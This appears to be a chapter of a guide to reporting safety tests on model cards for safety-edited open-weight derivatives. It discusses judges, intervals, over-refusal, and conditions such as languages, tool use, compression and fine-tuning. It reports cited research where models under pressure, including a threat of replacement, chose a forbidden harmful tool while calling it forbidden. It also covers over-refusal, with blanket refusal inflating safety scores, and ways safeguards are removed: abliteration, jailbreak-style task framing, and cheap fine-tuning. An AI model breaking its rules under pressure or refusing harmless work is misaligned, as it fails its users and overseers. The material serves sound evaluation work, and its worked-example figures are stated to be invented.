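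## Reporting what was tested and how narrow the tests were

After documenting the parent model and the edit, the hypothetical team has to measure how often the edited model gives harmful answers and describe the test in enough detail for an outside reader to understand what the measured rate covers.

The description of the testing is often weaker than the testing itself. In the card for *Llama-3.2-1B-Aegis-SFT-DPO*, ahczhg marks "Content safety scenarios" and "Edge cases and adversarial prompts" as tested. The space for sample outputs contains the words "Coming soon". ahczhg may have tested the model carefully, but a reader can't tell whether the tests used 5 requests or 5,000, or how many the model answered.

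### The minimum for an interpretable result

A reader needs ten pieces of information to interpret a harmful-answer rate. The entries in this table are invented, like the model.

| Item | Entry for the invented model |
|---|---|
| Test set and size | 400 harmful requests, and 250 harmless requests that sound sensitive |
| Hazards covered | Threats, harassment, fraud and weapons, with 100 harmful requests each |
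| Language | English only |
| Number of turns | One request and one answer |
| System prompt | None |
| Sampling settings | Temperature 0, one answer per request, at most 1,000 tokens |
| Judge | Two people labelled every answer without knowing which model wrote it. A third settled disagreements |
| Date and file | 21 to 25 September 2026, full 16-bit weights |
| Parent's score | Same requests, settings and judges, in the same week |
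| Overlap with the edit's data | Outsiders wrote the requests, and replaced 11 that closely resembled training requests |

A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message. If it includes an instruction to refuse unsafe requests, the test measures the model and the instruction together, and anyone who downloads the weights can leave the instruction out. They can also change the sampling settings. At temperature 0 the model always picks the most probable next token, but at higher temperatures the choice is partly random, so a user who asks the same thing five times may get four refusals and one harmful answer.

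In *Beyond Binary Labels*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe their set-up in one paragraph, in a way that a small team could copy. They report running 11 open-weight models at temperature 0.7, with no system prompt and no outside filter, and give the three other sampling settings. They also disclose that they switched off step-by-step reasoning in every model except gpt-oss-120b, where it can't be switched off.

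A derivative's score can be compared with its parent's only if both come from the same test set-up. The card for *Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct-abliterated*, a version of Meta's small chat model with its refusals removed, reports both models' scores on five general tests and links to the script. On MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test, the score fell from 16.35 to 14.35. The same table gives the parent 33.75 on BIG-bench Hard, a reasoning test, but Han and Takahashi report that the parent averaged 16.9 over BIG-bench Hard and the knowledge test MMLU. Both results could be right under the same set-up only if the parent had got practically every MMLU question wrong, so the set-ups probably differed. A publisher who copied the parent's score from one source and tested the derivative by the other's method could report a large change that the edit had not caused.

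Choosing between versions of an edit by their scores on the test requests counts as overlap, just as training on those requests does. If a team tries six versions and publishes the one with the best score, that score will probably be somewhat too good, because part of that version's lead was luck. The team needs one set of requests for choosing a version and another for the results it reports on the model card.

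### Four scores for public derivatives

Han and Takahashi's study is the most useful example for such a report to follow, partly because they disclose enough for readers to find its weaknesses. They score each model on four things.

| Score | Tests | Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Safety (harmful requests) | 5 | 4,239 |
| Resisting cyber misuse | 5 | 4,162 |
| Answering harmless requests | 3 | 2,137 |
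| General ability | 2 | 2,000 |

The score on a test in the first three groups is 100 minus the percentage of failures, and the score on a general ability test is the percentage of correct answers. Each test counts equally within its group, and each group counts equally in the overall average.

The scores are based on roughly 5,000 of the 12,538 prompts in these 15 tests, the 40% or so that were not used to build the safety patch. The smallest over-refusal test has 200 prompts, so about 80 of them determine a third of the over-refusal score. With 80 prompts, chance alone can move a result near 50% by about 11 points in either direction. The prompts used to build the patch came from the same 15 tests, so the scores measure how the patch handles familiar kinds of request, as Han and Takahashi acknowledge.

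To make the patch, Han and Takahashi run harmful and harmless prompts through the developer's chat version and record its internal state at the end of each prompt. For each layer, they subtract the average state for harmless prompts from the average for harmful ones and scale the result to length 1 to get a direction, v. They then add λv(vᵀW) to selected weight matrices W, which strengthens whatever those weights already contribute in that direction. The number λ sets the strength and is 0.2 in their main version for small models.

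The table gives average scores for the developer's chat version, the derivatives as published, and the same derivatives with the patch. Eight of the derivatives come from Llama-3.2-1B and four from Qwen3-1.7B.

| Score | Llama chat | Llama derivatives | With patch | Qwen chat | Qwen derivatives | With patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 55.8 | 50.9 | 59.3 | 64.0 | 64.7 | 68.2 |
| Cyber misuse | 61.0 | 56.1 | 59.1 | 62.3 | 60.1 | 69.0 |
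| Harmless requests | 27.4 | 30.0 | 27.9 | 46.4 | 26.3 | 24.4 |
| General ability | 16.9 | 7.3 | 7.3 | 31.2 | 22.0 | 22.6 |
| Average | 40.2 | 36.1 | 38.4 | 51.0 | 43.3 | 46.1 |

The Llama derivatives had lost about 5 points each on safety and cyber misuse, and more on general ability. The patch more than reversed the safety loss and recovered over half of the cyber loss, but it did not improve general ability. It also lowered scores on harmless requests by 2 points.

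The Qwen derivatives had a different problem, over-refusal. They were slightly safer than the chat version but had lost 20 points on harmless requests. The patch would look like a clear success from the first two rows alone, because it raised safety and cyber scores that were already close to the chat version's, but it also made the over-refusal slightly worse.

Other ways of building the patch had much worse side effects. One version, which used a single direction throughout the model at full strength, raised the Qwen derivatives' cyber score to 86.8 but lowered their score on harmless requests to 4.6, meaning they refused more than 95% of those requests. The four-part average still rose by 1.1 points, so even an average that includes over-refusal can rise when a model becomes close to useless.

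Han and Takahashi also tested two earlier methods on the Llama derivatives. SafetyLock, which had nearly eliminated harmful answers in its developers' own test, raised the safety score by only 5.8 points and lowered the score on harmless requests by 13.8 points and general ability by 6.2. The derivatives were ordinary public models rather than models trained to misbehave, and the test differed from the developers'. The other method, RESTA, matched the new patch's average gain of 2.3 points. Its safety gain was smaller than the patch's, and it slightly reduced over-refusal.

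The patch's side effects grew on larger models. For derivatives with 8 billion parameters, it raised safety scores by 1.3 points and lowered scores on harmless requests by 4.4. For those with 27 billion, it raised safety scores by 5.6 points and lowered scores on harmless requests by 7.6. The choice of prompts may be part of the cause. Han and Takahashi took their harmless prompts from the over-refusal and general-ability tests, and subtracting them probably pushed the patch away from normal answers to such prompts. When they used a general collection of instructions instead, two badly affected small models answered more harmless requests with the patch than without it.

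The general-ability scores of the small models deserve little weight. Each score is the average of MMLU and a second test. MMLU questions have four options, so guessing would earn about 25% on MMLU and bring the average to 12.5 even if every answer on the second test were wrong. The Llama derivatives averaged 7.3, probably because they lost points for the form of their answers as well as for wrong answers. Han and Takahashi also call this score a weak guide to side effects in models of that size.

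### How two models produced most of the safety loss

The eight Llama "fine-tunes" include Meta's raw model, which is not fine-tuned. Han and Takahashi say they added it to see whether the patch would help. Aegis, another of the eight, is derived from that raw model, so two of the eight never had the chat version's safeguards to lose.

Leaving these two out changes the result considerably:

| Average for the Llama derivatives | All eight | Without the raw model and Aegis |
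|---|---|---|
| Safety, compared with chat version | −4.9 | −1.3 |
| Cyber misuse, compared with chat version | −4.8 | +4.3 |
| General ability, compared with chat version | −9.5 | −8.4 |
| Four-part average, compared with chat version | −4.2 | −0.6 |
| Gain in four-part average from the patch | +2.3 | +1.0 |

The remaining six models had lost little safety and had become better at resisting cyber misuse. The patch made three of them worse overall. One of the six, a programming model, differs from the chat version by 18.3%, exactly as much as the raw model does, so it too may come from the raw model.

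Fine-tuning can weaken safeguards, as it apparently did in the Qwen programming model, but the Llama averages are poor evidence of this. The loss of general ability remains after the correction, though the doubts about that score still apply. Han and Takahashi found that removing any single model changed the patch's average gain by at most 0.7 points. Removing both models with the wrong parent reduces that gain by more than half.

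### What a name predicts

Once we know each model's parent, we can compare its name with its scores. According to its model card, Aegis is a content-safety model. The publisher of the "abliterated" model aimed to remove refusals. That model's weights differ from those of Meta's chat version by only 3.4%, which fits the "Instruct" in its name.

| Model | Likely parent | Safety | Cyber misuse | Harmless requests |
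|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct (chat version) | Raw model | 55.8 | 61.0 | 27.4 |
| Abliterated | Chat version | 53.9 | 61.7 | 25.4 |
| Aegis | Raw model | 41.6 | 31.1 | 26.6 |

The model without refusals scored 12 points higher on safety and 31 points higher on cyber misuse than the content-safety model. It also answered slightly fewer harmless requests than its parent model, although its name suggests it would answer more.

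The parent explains much of the gap between the two, but not why abliteration made so little difference. The abliteration may have failed, since Han and Takahashi measured the model's internal refusal direction and found it practically identical to the chat version's. The test conditions may also have reduced its effect. Every model in the study ran under a system prompt with the instruction that, for unsafe requests, "you must politely refuse to answer". Unlike a raw model, a descendant of the chat version has learned to follow such instructions, so the prompt probably widened the gap. Han and Takahashi point out that their results don't estimate how each model behaves under its own usual settings. Someone running the abliterated model at home, with no system prompt, could well see more harmful answers.

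Model names can also be ambiguous. Compared with its parent, a Qwen derivative called hh_harmful lost less than 3 points on safety, improved on cyber misuse, and had a 19-point lower rate of answering harmless requests. Han and Takahashi print sample answers from it and a larger sibling, and several are apologies and refusals. "Harmful" may therefore mean that the training data paired harmful requests with refusals.

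A model's name is still some evidence of how it behaves. The uncensored models that Sokhansanj tested complied far more often than ordinary ones. The label "uncensored" is therefore a good reason for suspicion, but any one model has to be judged by its test results.

### How much depends on the judge

A person or a model has to decide which answers count as harmful. In *Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment*, Shen, Fu and colleagues (2026) checked their own results by having two judge models label the same 400 answers. The answers were responses to HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, from a model they had trained to resist attacks. One judge was Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, and the other used a DeepSeek model.

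| | DeepSeek judge: unsafe | DeepSeek judge: safe |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard: unsafe | 36 | 26 |
| Llama Guard: safe | 13 | 325 |

Llama Guard labelled 62 of the 400 answers unsafe (15.5%), and the DeepSeek judge labelled 49 unsafe (12.3%). The judges agreed on 361 answers, just over 90%, but most of those were plainly safe. At least one judge labelled 75 answers unsafe, and both did so for only 36. The unsafe rate is therefore 18.8% if one judge's label is enough and 9% if both must agree.

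The choice of judge also affects how large an improvement looks. By Llama Guard's labels, training turned 252 unsafe answers into safe ones. The DeepSeek judge rated 246 of those new answers safe, but it rated only 146 cases as changing from unsafe to safe, mainly because it had rated fewer of the old answers unsafe. A DeepSeek model also wrote the training examples, so this audit is not as independent as Shen and colleagues describe it.

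Han and Takahashi used the majority label from three judge models, which all agreed on only 22.4% of about 276,000 answers. Each judge chose between two labels, so coin flips would have produced full agreement 25% of the time. Agreement can fall below that rate if one judge leans strongly towards "harmful" and another towards "safe", or if the software misreads some of their replies. Either would be a serious problem for the scores. Han and Takahashi treat the low agreement as a sign of difficult material, which seems too generous.

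Agreement was especially poor on over-refusal. The three judges were unanimous on 19 of 240 sampled answers to harmless requests. Their instructions may partly explain this. For eight of the 15 tests, including the over-refusal test, the judges saw only the answer, and their instructions referred to "the user's unsafe request" even when the request was harmless.

The main safety result also depends on which judge is used. On the Llama derivatives, the patch's safety gain is 8.5 points by majority label, 12.1 with the largest judge alone, and −0.1 with either of the other two alone. On the Qwen derivatives, a majority gain of 3.5 points becomes a loss of 22 with the smallest judge alone. The single-judge figures leave out up to two models per family for quality reasons. Han and Takahashi say that readers should take the direction of their results more seriously than the size. But for the Llama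 safety gain, even the direction depends on the judge, because two of the three show no improvement when used alone.

Some labels are plainly wrong. One 27-billion-parameter model replied to a harmful request with a string of exclamation marks and symbols, and most of the judges labeled this a successful attack. Their instructions for that test made the error likely, because under them any answer that did not clearly refuse counted as a success.

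Judge models match human labels more often when they have better instructions. Li and colleagues compared judges with human labels on 236 answers. Four ready-made safety classifiers matched the human label 69% to 87% of the time, and general models with a generic safety prompt matched it 81% to 87% of the time. General models reached 89% to 95% when each request came with its own written criteria for what would be harmful and what would be acceptable. The best of them, Hy3, had also written the criteria, which may have given it an advantage. A publisher who uses a judge model should name the exact version, publish its instructions and report how often it matched people on a sample of answers.

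Judge errors matter most when harmful answers are rare. If a model gives 20 harmful answers and 380 safe ones, a judge that wrongly flags 3% of safe answers adds about 11 false alarms to the 20. The invented team therefore used people to label its 1,300 answers, 650 from each model. At half a minute per answer, each reader needs about 11 hours. A small team can manage that, though reading harmful material for that long is unpleasant.

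### The invented model's results

The edit reduced harmful answers and increased wrong refusals. All the numbers in this part are invented.

| Result | Parent | Edited model | 95% interval for edited model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers to 400 harmful requests | 60 (15%) | 20 (5%) | 3.3% to 7.6% |
| Refusals of 250 harmless requests | 10 (4%) | 30 (12%) | 8.5% to 16.6% |

The interval shows how much the result could owe to the particular requests in the test. The team might have drawn a slightly easier or harder 400 from the same supply. If it repeated the test many times with fresh requests of the same kind, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate. For a failure rate p in n requests, the formula, known as the Wilson interval, is

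(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.05 and n = 400, the result is 3.3% to 7.6%. The parent's interval on the same requests is 11.8% to 18.8%, so luck is a very unlikely explanation for the fall. The parent's interval for wrong refusals is 2.2% to 7.2%, which is also clear of the edited model's.

Since both models received the same requests, the team can also count the answers that changed. Suppose the edit turned 48 harmful answers into safe ones and 8 safe answers into harmful ones. The net fall is 40 harmful answers, or 10 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 6.5 to 13.5 points. The 8 new failures are worth reading one by one, because they make up two fifths of the remaining harmful answers and are where the effects of the mislabelled training pairs would appear.

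The team should also give the count for each hazard. Of the 20 harmful answers, 11 were about weapons, 5 about harassment, 4 about threats and none about fraud. The rate for weapons is 11%, with an interval of 6.3% to 18.6%. Li and colleagues found the same kind of variation in real models. Three models had overall unsafe rates between 18.6% and 20.9%, but their rates on radiological and nuclear requests ranged from 11.6% to 26%. A company that worries mainly about one hazard could choose the wrong model if it saw only the totals.

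A model that shows no failures in 100 requests about fraud could still plausibly have a true failure rate as high as about 3%. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n requests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives an upper limit of approximately 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. To support a claim of fewer than one failure in 1,000 requests, the team would need about 3,000 requests without a failure.

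Whether the edit was worth making depends on what users ask. Suppose that of 100,000 requests to a shop's chatbot, 100 are harmful and 5,000 are harmless but sound sensitive, and that both kinds resemble the test prompts. The parent model would give 15 harmful answers and refuse 200 harmless requests. The edited model would give 5 harmful answers and refuse 600 harmless requests. The edit would therefore prevent 10 harmful answers but add 400 wrong refusals. That might be worthwhile if the 10 answers concern weapons, but not if they are rude messages. Readers can make this comparison only if the model card gives both the harmful-answer rate and the wrong-refusal rate.

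### Why no interval covers other kinds of request

The interval for the harmful-answer rate applies only to requests like the 400 in the test. With 4,000 requests and the same rate, the interval would shrink to roughly 4.4% to 5.7%, but it would still apply only to single requests in English about the same four hazards.

Li and colleagues measured how much the form of a request can change the rate of unsafe answers. They embedded harmful requests in ordinary-looking tasks that set a role, a tone and a format. All 11 models gave unsafe answers more often, at 1.9 to 8.4 times the rate on the main set of requests, and eight did so more than 40% of the time. Older jailbreak templates had much less effect, and one model was slightly safer with them than without, so a team that tested only those templates would have missed most of the problem.

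The smallest of these multipliers would raise the invented model's 5% to 9.5%, and the largest would raise it to 42%. Both are well above the interval of 3.3% to 7.6%. The edited model might do better or worse than the models in the study, so these figures aren't forecasts. But they show that the uncertainty from untested kinds of request can be several times larger than the uncertainty the formula captures, so the card needs to name those untested conditions separately.

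### Whether the test measures safety at all

A good score can also come from something other than safe behaviour. In *What Does a Safety Label Measure?*, Barrios and Barrios (2026) looked for shortcuts in six tests of whether a model can judge if a request is safe in a pictured scene. In one test, the pictures of unsafe scenes tended to be larger files. A rule that labelled every picture with a side longer than 640 pixels unsafe, regardless of content, was right 82.3% of the time. Of the seven commercial models they tried, only Claude Opus 5.5 did better. On a corrected set of pictures, the rule did no better than chance.

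Only one of the six tests leaked answers through its image files, but in another, models could rank the requests by danger about as well without the picture as with it. Barrios and Barrios also found that a correct label didn't guarantee a useful answer. For example, a user standing on a railway track asks for camera settings to photograph trains. One model labelled the scene unsafe when asked to, but when answering the user, it explained shutter speeds and didn't mention the track.

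Text tests allow similar shortcuts. If every harmful request mentions a weapon and no harmless one does, a model can get a perfect score by refusing any request that mentions a weapon. The invented team's 250 harmless requests guard against this only if they use the same vocabulary as the harmful ones. For example, a question about storing a hunting rifle safely is a much better test than one about baking.

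The crudest way for a model to get a low unsafe rate is to refuse everything, which a separate usefulness score can reveal. Li and colleagues scored usefulness from 0 to 3. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had consistently low unsafe rates but scored below 1.5 on usefulness in most categories, and they suspect that blanket refusal explains some of its apparent safety. Llama-3.1-8B scored about as low on usefulness but was unsafe 41% of the time, so an unhelpful model isn't necessarily safe.

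A broader criticism of safety tests is that they allow "safetywashing", in which a developer could build a more capable model and present its higher safety scores as progress on safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) compared models' results on safety tests with their results on tests of general ability. Many of the safety scores rose with general ability and with the computing power used in training. Ren and colleagues wanted safety research to concentrate on measures that capability alone doesn't improve.

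The models in that study are now old, and later results suggest that the link varies between tests. Among the four developers' chat versions that Han and Takahashi scored, the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model had by far the highest general ability, at 51.4, and the lowest safety score, at 55.0. Four models are too few to settle the matter, especially since the judges disagreed so often, but anyone claiming that more capable models generally look safer would have to explain results like this one.

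The original criticism has limited force against a safety-edited derivative, because the derivative starts with the same abilities as its parent. If the harmful-answer rate falls while general ability stays level, extra capability can't explain the fall. The hypothetical team hasn't tested general ability, so it can't yet make this argument. It should either run such a test or say on the model card that it did not.

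Publishers of derivatives can mislead more easily by choosing the test that most resembles their training data, the judge that flags the fewest answers, or the raw model as the point of comparison. They can also report true results selectively. The invented team could open its card with "no harmful answers in 100 requests about fraud" and leave the 11% figure for weapons in a table near the end. A publisher can largely prevent this by choosing the tests and the headline measure before seeing any results, and saying so on the card.

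## Stating what was not tested and what could undo the edit

Choosing the tests in advance limits selective reporting, but it gives no information about requests that no test covered. The invented model's harmful-answer rate of 5% applies only to single requests in English about four hazards. Many publishers cover everything else with a sentence such as "may produce harmful content". Chae and colleagues object that such disclaimers don't describe the tests, the observed failures, or the conditions that make the model less safe. The quoted disclaimer is true of practically every chat model, so it can't help a reader choose between two of them or decide what to check before using one.

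A reader can act on a gap if the publisher names the hazard, the condition and a sensible next step. For the invented model, one entry could be: "We tested single requests only. Before you release a chatbot, try your own harassment requests after ten or more friendly messages." *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) gives a good example by listing its limits in one sentence. The largest models had about 7 billion parameters, both judges were language models, and the tests left out privacy leaks, multi-turn attacks, prompt extraction, and every language except English.

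### A grid of hazards and conditions

The safety card template by Chae and colleagues has tick boxes for "known unknowns", including behaviour across languages, tool use and images, but none for compressed copies or changed system prompts. A grid can show that a team tested one hazard in Portuguese and skipped another, which a tick box can't.

As before, the model and all its entries and numbers are invented. After its main test, the team runs four more in October 2026. It gives the model 25 requests per hazard in Portuguese, tries 50 requests under a system prompt for a shop assistant, repeats the full test on its own 4-bit copy, and fine-tunes the model once on harmless emails. "Tested" means at least 100 requests for that hazard, labelled by people. "Partly" means fewer requests, or one example of a condition that can vary widely.

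| Condition | Threats | Harassment | Fraud | Weapons | Wrong refusals | Other hazards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short English chats | Tested | Tested | Tested | Tested | Tested | Untested |
| Portuguese | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Untested | Untested |
| Other languages | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Long conversations | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |
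| Tool use | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Images | Text only | Text only | Text only | Text only | Text only | Text only |
| Changed system prompt | Untested | Partly | Partly | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| The team's 4-bit copy | Tested | Tested | Tested | Tested | Tested | Untested |
| Other compressed copies | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |
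| Further fine-tuning | Untested | Untested | Partly | Partly | Untested | Untested |

Of the 54 cells that apply to a text-only model, 36 are untested. Without the last column, readers could take the four hazards for a complete list and assume the team had also looked at self-harm or hacking.

Narrow row names also keep readers from assuming that a test covered more than it did. If the team had a single row for compressed copies and marked it "tested", a reader might trust a stranger's 3-bit version.

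The team should also link each tested or partly tested cell to its result, because a tested cell isn't necessarily safe. The cell for weapons in short English chats is tested, for example, and 11% of the answers were harmful. In Portuguese, to take another example, the model gave 9 harmful answers to 100 requests, compared with 5 for the same requests in English. That difference is too small to show that Portuguese is worse, but it doesn't show that Portuguese is as safe.

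### Other languages

A model can score well on safety in English and very badly in another language. Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, tested Meta's Llama 3.1 chat models on 1,400 harmful prompts in each of 12 European languages. Two safety classifiers labelled the answers, and a third model settled disagreements. The 8-billion-parameter model gave harmful answers to 0.6% of the English prompts and 34.55% of the Latvian ones.

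They also tested whether safety training in English carries over to other languages. They trained versions of the two models from which other people had removed refusals, using 2,889 English preference pairs in which the preferred answer was always a refusal. The table shows harmful-answer rates for some of the languages.

| Language | 8B, Meta's chat version | 8B, English-only training | 70B, Meta's chat version | 70B, English-only training |
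|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.6% | 0.9% | 3.3% | 0.05% |
| Portuguese | 3.6% | 0.4% | 1.8% | 1.4% |
| Slovak | 12.2% | 3.6% | 2.4% | 13.5% |
| Slovenian | 33.7% | 2.1% | 7.4% | 19.8% |
| Latvian | 34.6% | 6.2% | 5.6% | 7.5% |

English-only training carried over well to other languages in the smaller model and poorly in the larger one, which had an almost perfect English score but answered a fifth of the Slovenian prompts harmfully. Krasnodębska and colleagues write that training on all 12 languages gave the lowest rates of harmful answers at both sizes, but their figures support this only for the larger model. In the smaller model, which has 8 billion parameters, the rate averaged 2.5% across the languages after English-only training and 3.5% after training on all 12.

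The invented model has 8 billion parameters and 2,000 English pairs, so the study is mildly encouraging for the team. But the researchers generated their training and test prompts with the same process, which probably made the transfer look easier than it would be with real requests. The team can cite the study as a reason for hope, but it can't use a result from another model to fill a cell in its grid.

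*How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) reports that multilingual safety training narrowed the gap between languages for the chat models with the largest gaps, but often increased refusals of harmless prompts that closely resembled harmful ones. The increase was slight for the Apertus model family and substantial for Olmo. A publisher who adds languages to the training data should therefore also test for wrong refusals in those languages.

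### Tools, long tasks and system prompts

Many developers connect chat models to tools, functions the model can call to send an email, look up a record or move money. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested whether a refusal in chat carries over to tool calls. They wrote 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law, and gave five open-weight models matching versions of each request with and without tools. They used fixed rules to classify calls as unsafe, for instance when the model requested protected health data or left out a required approval.

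The models refused 44% to 76% of the harmful requests in chat. When they had tools, they made an unsafe call for some of the requests they had refused, from 10% for Command R, a 7-billion-parameter model from Cohere, to 52% for Qwen3-14B. Command R's low rate is weak evidence of safety, because it called a tool for only 11% of harmful requests and every one of those calls was unsafe.

The wording of the requests also differed. Only the versions with tools named the tool to use, and this more direct wording may account for some of the gap. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026), an earlier study, also found models that refused in text but made the forbidden call, so the basic result doesn't depend on one set of prompts.

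In these refusal tests the user asks for something harmful, so they can't detect when a model with tools chooses a harmful action for a user who asked for nothing harmful. Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues (2025), in *PropensityBench*, gave models a task, a safe tool and a harmful tool, and told them not to use the harmful one. The safe tool always returned an error. Messages then put the model under growing pressure, such as a deadline or a threat to replace it.

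Llama 3.1 8B, the same size as the invented model, chose the harmful tool in 37.6% of scenarios without pressure and 66.5% with it. When the researchers gave the harmful tool a harmless-sounding name but kept the warning, the rate was 83.7%. Across all 12 models, the average under pressure was 46.9%, although the models almost always said the harmful tool was forbidden when asked directly. The test was deliberately harsh, because a model could finish the task only by breaking the rule, so the rates don't predict how often an ordinary assistant would misbehave. They do show that asking a model whether it would do something is a poor substitute for testing its behavior.

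A run could last for up to 156 interactions, which makes the study relevant to long conversations too. But pressure rose as the run went on, so the effects of length and pressure are hard to separate. Llama 3.1 8B failed early, at an average pressure level of 1.2 out of 12, which suggests that length had little to do with most of its failures. A more direct test for a chatbot would be to take requests that the model refused at the start of a conversation and repeat them after many harmless messages.

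System prompts also change the results. Gupta and colleagues ran each request under three system prompts. The table shows how often a request that a model refused in chat led to an unsafe tool call.

| Model | Neutral prompt | With safety reminders | Encouraging tool use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 63% | 39% | 58% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 37% | 11% | 25% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 25% | 3% | 20% |
| Mistral-7B | 25% | 23% | 49% |
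| Command R 7B | 8% | 4% | 18% |

Each figure comes from at most 128 requests, so small differences mean little. Safety reminders helped every model, but Mistral-7B barely improved and Qwen3-14B still made many unsafe calls. Encouraging tool use roughly doubled the rate of unsafe calls for the two smallest models and slightly lowered it for the others. A publisher who tests with one system prompt should print it in full, since the next developer will almost certainly write a different one.

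If a model accepts images, the danger may be visible only in the image, as with the user on the railway track in the study by Barrios and Barrios. Text requests can't cover that case. The invented model takes only text, so the grid has "text only" in that row to show that the condition doesn't apply. "Untested" would wrongly suggest that the model accepts images.

### Compressed copies

People who run models on their own computers often use a 4-bit copy. Publishers tend to check that such a copy still writes well, and Kadadekar tested whether this check is enough. The study covers 51 combinations of six small models and several compression formats. In nine of them, the quality score stayed within two points of the original or improved, but the refusal rate fell by at least ten points. In the worst case, a 4-bit copy of Llama-3.2-1B, refusals fell by 68 points while the quality score rose.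 The largest fall in the study was 57 points when measured using a judge model's labels.

Compression can also shift behaviour the other way. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, compared three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters with their 4-bit copies, after registering the main tests in advance. On 400 jailbreak prompts, the original Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0% and the copy with 34.8%. The copy also refused more harmless requests written in the style of jailbreaks, so it had become more cautious in general and no better at recognising harm. Qwen2.5-3B showed no clear change on those prompts. In a harder test, where the reply had already begun to comply, its copy went on to give harmful content in 24.2% of cases, compared with 18.0% for the original. Qwen3-4B showed no significant change in either test.

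The amount of compression doesn't predict how it will affect a model's behavior. Two copies of Qwen2.5-3B used the same average number of bits per weight, but only one behaved differently from the original. Kaya traced the changes to the particular rounding errors in each copy, since random errors of the same size had almost no effect on average.

The two studies even got opposite results on Llama-3.2-3B, where two of Kadadekar's 4-bit copies refused over 20 points less often than the original. They used different compression methods and requests, so both results may be right. Their results were fairly similar for one popular format, Q4_K_M, which changed refusals by less than three points in Kadadekar's six models and had no clear effect on the two that Kaya tried. That makes it a reasonable first choice for the invented team, but eight tests on small models aren't enough evidence for the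 team to skip testing its own file.

The team should compare overall rates and not worry about a few changed answers. In Kaya's study, the judge's label changed on 3% to 10% of prompts even for 8-bit copies, which are nearly identical to the original, but the overall rate did not clearly change.

### Fine-tuning on harmless data

Publishers expect other people to fine-tune open-weight models, usually for reasons unrelated to safety. The public derivatives that Han and Takahashi tested were weak evidence of the effects, partly because some never had the chat version's safeguards. In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem with a controlled experiment that started from six known chat models. They trained these models on 1,000 harmless examples in one of nine languages and repeated this with different settings.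 They then tested the resulting models and the originals, 357 in total, on 440 harmful requests in English and in the training language.

The results varied widely between models. Gemma-3-1B often complied with twice as many harmful requests after training, while Qwen3-0.6B mostly complied with fewer, possibly because the training had damaged it. Changes in general ability poorly predicted changes in safety.

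Gemma-3-4B is the most important case for anyone writing a model card. After training on Portuguese examples, it complied with four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese as before. Its compliance in English generally fell when the training was in another language. A Brazilian shop that fine-tuned such a model on its own emails and then ran a standard English safety test would probably find nothing wrong.

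Hawkins and colleagues deliberately used strong training settings, which may have exaggerated the changes, but they still saw changes in safety when they tried gentler settings on a smaller set of models. The models had at most 4 billion parameters, so the size of the effect on the invented model is unknown. It is still reasonable to tell people who fine-tune it to repeat the safety test afterwards, in every language their users speak.

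Nobody requires people who release safety-edited models to state what they did not test or what could undo the edit. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that there is no mechanism for evaluating derivative models before people use them.

### What a card can claim about durability

A user can also try to remove the edit. The UK AI Security Institute says people can remove the safeguards in open-weight models quickly and cheaply. Casper and colleagues say that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a defence can only make removal more expensive. Calling a model "tamper-resistant" is therefore uninformative unless the publisher also says which changes it tried, how much effort went into them and what happened.

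Casper and colleagues note that developers of defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training examples, while outside testers have found that the best defences last for only several hundred training steps. Part of this difference may come from the units, because a step usually processes several examples. For instance, 300 steps with 16 examples each would use 4,800 examples. Researchers also measure effort in tokens or computing time, and there is no agreed standard. A publisher should give both the number of steps and the number of examples.

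Even an edit that withstands thousands of training steps can offer little protection in practice. Casper and colleagues estimate that running that many steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. They consider it an open question whether anyone can build in enough resistance to be a serious obstacle. Defences that last tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

The most promising method is to filter dangerous material out of the original training data. In joint research with EleutherAI and the University of Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute found that this could be more than ten times as effective against deliberate fine-tuning as defences added later. Publishers of derivatives can't use it, because the parent model's developer has already done the training. According to Casper and colleagues, it also seems to work for broad areas of scientific knowledge but not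 for behaviour such as refusing harmful requests. A model that has never learned about a biological threat can still answer questions about it if a user supplies a textbook or scientific paper.

Few developers report tests of this kind. Among ten widely downloaded model families released in 2025, Casper and colleagues found such tests only for OpenAI's gpt-oss. Other developers may have run them without publishing the results.

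The invented team can't afford a serious attempt to break its own edit, but it can report what it did:

| Later change | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Compression to 4 bits | One standard conversion | Harmful answers went from 20 to 26 out of 400, which could be chance |
| Fine-tuning on harmless English emails | 1,000 emails, 125 steps of 8 emails each | Harmful answers about fraud and weapons went from 11 to 24 out of 200. The parent gave 34 |
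| Deliberate removal of the edit | Not tried | Assume that it is easy |

In the second row, one short training run on ordinary emails brought back 13 of the 23 harmful answers that the edit had prevented on these two hazards. If the team reported only that the edit is "robust to compression", it would leave out this result, which a shop that plans to fine-tune the model needs far more than the first row.

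### Why the list is never complete

The grid changes one condition at a time, but real users combine them. A shop in Brazil might fine-tune the 4-bit copy, add its own system prompt and serve customers in Portuguese. Combinations can matter, since harmful answers from Gemma-3-4B increased only when the testers used the training language.

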